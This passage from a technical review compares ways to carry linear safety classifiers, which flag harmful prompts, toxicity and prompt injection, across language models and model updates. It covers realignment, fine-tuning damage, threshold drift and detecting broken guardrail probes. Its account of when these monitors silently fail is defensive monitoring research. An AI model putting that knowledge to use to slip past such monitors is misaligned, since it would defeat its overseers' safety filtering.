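up to scale, where C is the matrix behind the Procrustes rotation. Kim and Han's method therefore amounts to using C itself as the map, as ridge does under a very heavy penalty.

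In these coordinates, the directions for the same contrast had an average cosine of 0.79 between Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi models, but only 0.19 between Gemma-2 and those four. Logistic regressions trained on the other families' anchor coordinates reached a mean AUROC of 0.95 when tested on the four similar families. But several contrasts were easy because their two classes came from different datasets. The AUROC was 1.00 for toxic comments against news articles, and 0.77 for anger against joy, where both classes came from one dataset.

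Kim and Han chose each model's layer by how well that layer's directions agreed with those of other model families. This appears to require labelled examples from every model, including the one they treat as new.

Leask and Al Moubayed use a much shorter sum. They write the source model's classifier as a combination of about ten of its activations, then replace each one with the target's activation for the same text. This gives a classifier for the target after running only about ten texts through it. Like the longer sums, this method moves the weights by the steering rule, so the result is correct only if the two models differ by little more than a rotation.

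## When alignment is worth its cost

Aligned transfer needs fewer labels than training a native classifier, but it uses more of most other resources because it involves two models instead of one. Whether it is worth using depends on how hard it is to get labels for the new model and how much accuracy the transfer loses.

### What each option requires

| Expense | Direct transfer | Aligned transfer | Native classifier |
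|---|---|---|---|
| Access to activations | Target | Source and target | Target |
| Texts to run beforehand | None | About 600, through both models | A few hundred with labels, through the target |
| Layer | Same as in the source | A counterpart in the target | Chosen using the labels |
| Fitting | None | One map per pair of layers | One regression per concept |
| Setting the threshold | Benign prompts | Benign prompts | Benign prompts |
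| Validation | Labelled prompts | Labelled prompts | Labelled prompts kept out of training |

All three options need the target's activations, which companies that sell access to models online rarely provide. Aligned transfer also needs the source's activations on the anchor texts, but saving them takes about 10 megabytes for 600 texts and a width of 4,096. Maps can be applied in sequence, so later upgrades don't require returning to the first model. When Alpman and Altun moved classifiers through an intermediate model, with separate anchor texts for each step, the median chain kept 96% to 99.9% of direct alignment's AUROC above chance, depending on the task, while the worst chain kept 47%.

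Alignment takes little computation. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it reads, so running 600 sentences of 40 tokens through an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations, which one data-centre GPU can do in a few seconds. Fitting a rotation to 600 pairs takes fewer operations, and training a linear classifier on stored activations takes fewer still. Das and Fioretto put the training at 2.47 billion operations for Qwen2.5-7B, which uses about 15 billion to process a single token.

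Choosing the layer, setting the threshold and validating the result take more of a developer's time. A successor model can use the same layer as the source model. For an unrelated model, a poor choice of layer can greatly reduce the classifier's performance, as the TruthfulQA results at two depths showed, and a developer without target labels would not notice the drop.

Once the map and the classifier are combined into a single weight vector, an aligned classifier takes the same compute to run as a native one. Alpman and Altun measured less than 0.004 milliseconds per prompt on four processor threads. On the same hardware, a text classifier built on MiniLM took 42 milliseconds and a larger prompt-injection detector took 158. Computing anchor coordinates from all layers took about 7 milliseconds and 148 megabytes, because it involves comparing every prompt with the stored activations of every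 anchor.

### Retraining when the labelled texts survive

Anyone who still has the labelled texts can retrain the classifier, which usually takes less work than aligning it. Retraining on the 450 prompts of XSTest takes 450 passes through the new model, while aligning with 600 anchor texts takes 1,200 passes, because each text must go through both models. A careful developer would run the labelled prompts through the new model anyway to test the transferred classifier, and that run produces the activations needed for retraining.

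Alpman and Altun accept this and recommend alignment only when the texts are unavailable. For example, a vendor could share a classifier's weights and its model's activations on public sentences without revealing any customer prompts.

Lost training texts can sometimes be replaced with new labelled examples. Public datasets cover common concepts such as harmfulness, and language models can write or label new examples. Das and Fioretto had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 100 malicious and 100 benign prompts for one of their privacy tests, and Bakker and Louizos had Llama-Guard-3-8B label the replies in their safety experiments. Alignment is therefore most useful for concepts whose examples outsiders can't easily recreate, such as a company's internal policy or a pattern of abuse known from a few confidential incidents. Alpman and Altun's comparisons use each dataset's original labels, so they don't show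 whether an aligned classifier would beat a native one trained on machine-made labels.

Alignment is more useful when a developer has many classifiers to transfer, because the same map can be used for every classifier at a given layer. A developer with fifty classifiers at one layer can fit one map instead of collecting fifty sets of labelled texts for training. They would still need labelled texts for each concept to validate all fifty.

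### How often updates make a classifier go stale

Duan measured how often a classifier stops working when developers update the model it was trained on. The classifiers were logistic regressions for four properties, trained on the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan applied up to twelve updates to each model and tested the unchanged classifiers at six layers, with five training samples per layer, for 2,520 tests in total. All classifiers had an AUROC of at least 0.75 before the update. A "large drop" is a loss of at least 0.05 in AUROC, and a "failure" is an AUROC below 0.70 after the update.

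| Update | Tests | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization to 8 or 4 bits | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Other quantization of weights | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

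Quantization is designed to preserve a model's outputs, and evidently keeps its activations much the same too, while fine-tuning is not designed to preserve outputs. Merging the LoRA correction into the weights made no difference, so the damage from fine-tuning comes from the change in the weights rather than from how the model runs.

The property that the classifier detects mattered almost as much as the update:

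| Property | Median AUROC before | Median change | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information in the text | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful prompt | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situation | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Unsafe prompt (XSTest) | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

Classifiers for personal information account for 179 of the 231 failures. This may be partly because two of the seven fine-tuning conditions trained the model to remove personal information from text, which changes how it handles what these classifiers detect. Duan also suggests, but did not test, that such narrow details occupy low-variance directions, which fine-tuning moves more easily.

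The contrast between quantization and fine-tuning is convincing because it appears in both models and at any threshold between 0.03 and 0.07 for what counts as a large drop. The exact percentages are less reliable because the merged LoRA tests nearly duplicate the plain LoRA ones, and the five training samples at each layer overlap heavily. Apart from these repetitions, the fine-tuning results come from four separate training runs for each of the two models.

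In Duan's repair experiment, the median loss for XSTest classifiers after fine-tuning was at most 0.01. Bakker and Louizos used the same prompts and similar refusal training, but their ordinary classifiers lost 0.05 to 0.08 on Qwen2.5-7B. Training a model to refuse therefore doesn't always harm a classifier for unsafe prompts, and a developer can't predict the loss from the kind of fine-tuning alone.

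### Predicting the damage before testing

Duan next asked whether a developer could predict which classifiers an update would damage before running any labelled prompts through the updated model. The predictor used the type of update, the property being classified, the layer, and two kinds of measurement from the original model: the classifier's accuracy and how well separated the two classes were. Duan compared it with lookup tables that return the average loss in similar past cases, and scored both by the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses.

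| Left out of the training data | Best lookup table | Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update at a time | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| One property | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The predictor ranks the risks fairly well, though its margin on an unseen model was below the minimum of 0.05 that Duan had set in advance. It is useful for deciding which classifiers to test first, but Duan does not treat it as a replacement for testing. Rechecking the 30% of classifiers it ranked as riskiest found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the alternatives did. However, it learns from earlier updates whose effects someone measured with labels, so a developer facing a first update cannot train it.

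### What each repair recovers

Duan tried the repairs from least to most demanding, starting with realignment and ending with full retraining. Realignment here means aligned transfer from the updated model back to the old one, with one map for each layer. Duan counted a classifier as repaired if it regained at least half of its lost AUROC or if its AUROC rose back above 0.70.

Of 216 tests, 105 needed no repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. Scores for personal information classifiers had fallen by 0.13 to 0.15, and realignment brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Scores for harmful prompt classifiers returned to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951 originally. Random rotations and maps fitted on shuffled pairs made the classifiers much worse, so the repair depended on matching the same text in both models. These scores are for the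 best of the unlabelled maps, and picking the best one may have required labels.

In a separate set of 42 tests, full retraining recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Retraining and realignment did about equally well, so the choice between them depends on whether the labelled prompts still exist. Both results also show that fine-tuning moved the information without destroying it.

The experiment provides little evidence about recalibrating the scores. Recalibration that keeps the scores in the same order can't change AUROC, so it couldn't have improved the AUROC of a classifier whose ranking had become worse.

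### Why a threshold can fail when the ranking survives

Suppose the scores of safe prompts have a mean of 0, those of unsafe prompts have a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of the safe prompts. Now suppose an update changes all the scores in the same way, but the threshold stays the same.

| Change in the scores | AUROC | Safe prompts flagged | Unsafe prompts caught |
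|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 5% | 64% |
| All rise by 0.8 | 0.92 | 20% | 88% |
| All fall by 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.7% | 33% |
| All double | 0.92 | 21% | 88% |

The prompts keep the same ranking by score, so AUROC stays at 0.92, but the filter either blocks four times as many harmless requests or misses two thirds of the harmful ones. An affine map only partly corrects this. Its shift matches the average scores on the anchor texts, which may differ from the monitored prompts, and if its linear part is a rotation, it cannot undo a change of scale.

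AUROC can also hide worse ranking among the highest scores. Duan's harmful-prompt classifiers lost a median of only 0.024 AUROC, but the share of harmful prompts they caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points. The second figure is noisy because 1% of roughly 150 harmless test prompts is one or two prompts.

Changing the prompts can shift the scores more than changing the model. Tsatsos's thresholds caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest but only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, because the toxic prompts received lower scores. Alpman and Altun found the opposite error. They set a threshold to flag 5% of the benign prompts in a prompt-injection dataset, and the transferred classifiers then flagged 31% of the safe prompts in XSTest. Native classifiers flagged 27%, so nearly all of the excess came from the change of prompts rather than the transfer.

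The remedy is to run the new model on benign prompts from the traffic the classifier will monitor, score them, and set the threshold to flag the desired share of them. Benign prompts are the easiest labeled examples to collect because most ordinary traffic is benign. Alpman and Altun did this with 125 safe XSTest prompts and tested on the other 125, repeating the split 100 times.

| Intended false alarms | Median false alarms | 95th percentile | Unsafe prompts caught |
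|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 4.5% | 70% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 10.2% | 81% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 17.1% | 90% |

The median is close to the target, as it would be for any classifier, because the two halves come from the same source. Single splits can miss the target by a wide margin, partly because the test half is also small. At a 1% target, only one or two of the 125 prompts determine the threshold, so a strict filter needs many more benign prompts.

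Resetting the threshold only partly restores a classifier's accuracy when its ranking of examples has also worsened. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) describes a classifier for harmful prompts that was trained on a clean model and applied to a copy whose safety training had been compromised by fine-tuning on a small number of samples. Resetting the threshold with 100 benign prompts raised balanced accuracy (the average of the share of harmful prompts caught and the share of benign prompts let through) from 0.602 to 0.713. In another of the paper's tests, on a Llama model, the reset improved results in eight of twelve combinations of layer and random seed and worsened them in the other four. Benign prompts alone can't reveal how the scores of harmful prompts have shifted.

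Benign prompts are also useful for detecting when a model update has damaged a classifier. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) compared three checks. Estimating the false-alarm rate at the current threshold on a trusted set of benign prompts detected most of the damaging updates, while a check on ranking missed most. A general test for distribution shift also detected most, but it flagged about half of the harmless updates too. The paper appears to judge damage largely by the false-alarm rate, which favours the check that measures that rate directly. An update could also lower the scores of harmful prompts alone, which only labelled harmful prompts would reveal.

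### Averaging over several source models

A developer who has classifiers for several older models can combine them. Alpman and Altun rotated the mean-difference classifier from each source model into the target's activation space, scaled the weight vectors to the same length and averaged them. They used only sources from other model families, which gave four or five for each of the six targets. The entries are median AUROCs.

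| Task | One source | Average of sources | Average, 20,000 anchor texts | Native mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 0.979 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| XSTest | 0.967 | 0.976 | 0.975 | 0.980 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.808 | 0.821 | 0.838 | 0.865 |
| MATH-500 | 0.771 | 0.781 | 0.783 | 0.780 |

Averaging across sources helped on at least five of the six targets for every task. Different sources make different errors, which partly cancel in the average. The average did about as well as the best single source on two tasks and came within 0.011 of it on the others, although finding the best source would have required target labels. On XSTest, the interval that allows for models shared between pairs includes zero, so the gain from averaging is uncertain there.

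The weights still combine into a single vector, so averaging adds no computation at run time. It does take more work beforehand, because each source needs its own classifier, activations on the anchor texts and map. Most of the benefit comes from the second model family, which added 0.003 to 0.011, while a third added less than 0.004. If the labelled texts no longer exist, the developer can average only over models that already have a classifier. Averaging therefore suits an organisation that already monitors several models, but building extra source classifiers for a gain of about 0.01 is hard to justify.

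When several source models are available, choosing among them can also help. Bakker and Louizos's selection rule raised the AUROC for predicting correct mathematics solutions to 0.780, from an average of 0.752 over all sources, but it requires labels on every source model.

### Four cases

| Situation | Favoured option | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned successor, old labels at hand | Native classifier | Strong |
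| Unrelated model, old labels deleted | Aligned transfer | Moderate for properties of the prompt |
| Unrelated model, 50 new labels | Native if the labels are balanced, otherwise aligned | Moderate if balanced, weak otherwise |
| Classifier of the model's own behaviour | Native classifier | Moderate |

Suppose a company fine-tunes its chat model and still has the 450 labeled prompts used to train its harmfulness classifier. It should run them through the new model and use the activations to test the old classifier and train a new one. Tsatsos's native classifiers beat the unchanged ones by only 0.006 to 0.033 on XSTest, so retraining may gain little. But Duan's results show that keeping the old classifier can reduce performance much more, and the company can't reliably predict from the update which will happen. The old classifier beat the native one on one chat model in Tsatsos's OR-Bench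 test, so it makes sense to compare both on held-out prompts and keep the better one. If the update only quantizes the model, a spot check is enough, since just 16 of Duan's 840 quantization tests showed a large drop.

Suppose a company moves from a Llama model to an unrelated Qwen model after deleting its old labels, so that it has only the old classifier's weights. Direct transfer would be impossible or perform at chance, and the company has no labels for retraining. Aligned transfer is favoured mainly because neither alternative is workable, but it also works well for many properties of the prompt. Alpman and Altun's mean-difference classifiers kept about 95% or more of the native classifiers' above-chance AUROC on harmful requests and difficult problems. The evidence is only moderate because some transfers fail without warning, as Lee and Kondor's jailbreaking classifier did on Mistral.

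The company should therefore label a few prompts for validation, even if it can't label enough for training. For a classifier with a true AUROC of 0.9, the usual formula for sampling error gives a 95% interval of about ±0.09 with 25 positive and 25 negative examples, and ±0.06 with 50 of each. Either sample is large enough to tell an AUROC of 0.67 from 0.90, but not 0.90 from 0.95.

For an unrelated model with 50 new labels, half of them positive, a native classifier is the better choice on most tasks, because Alpman and Altun's single-source transfers only matched native classifiers trained on between about 4 and 57 balanced labels. The exception was MATH-500, where the two were about equal. Combining them helped slightly on that task, where a classifier trained on 64 labels and held close to the averaged transferred direction scored 0.793, compared with 0.780 for a native one. However,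 the test had only 108 problems, and the same method made results worse on XSTest.

The transferred classifier is the safer choice, however, if the 50 labels are a random sample of traffic in which the concept is rare. If 7.5% of messages are toxic, as in Lee and Kondor's data, 50 messages would contain about four toxic ones, too few to train on. The labels are better used to set the transferred classifier's threshold. The developer could also have people label the messages that the transferred classifier scores highest, which would find more positives for training a native classifier later. Lee and Kondor's figures support transfer in this situation, though only over native logistic regressions.

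When a classifier predicts the model's own behaviour, such as whether it gives in to the user or answers safely, its labels describe the old model, and even a perfect map can't update them. Transferred classifiers did worse than native ones on sycophancy, and on mathematics they failed on GPT-OSS-20B, where native ones worked. New labels are often easy to get, because a second model can grade the replies automatically. But the case for retraining is not conclusive, since the sycophancy test was small and classifiers that predicted which option a model would choose transferred almost without loss.

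Native classifiers are harder to train when the behaviour is rare. Only 1% to 5% of the newer models' replies to the BeaverTails prompts were unsafe, so collecting 50 unsafe replies could take 5,000 attempts. Transfer is not a dependable alternative. On GPT-OSS-20B, the transferred BeaverTails classifiers averaged 0.575 with a standard error of 0.126, which is compatible with both chance and useful accuracy. A developer in this position needs prompts that provoke the behaviour more often, both to train a native classifier and to test a transferred one.
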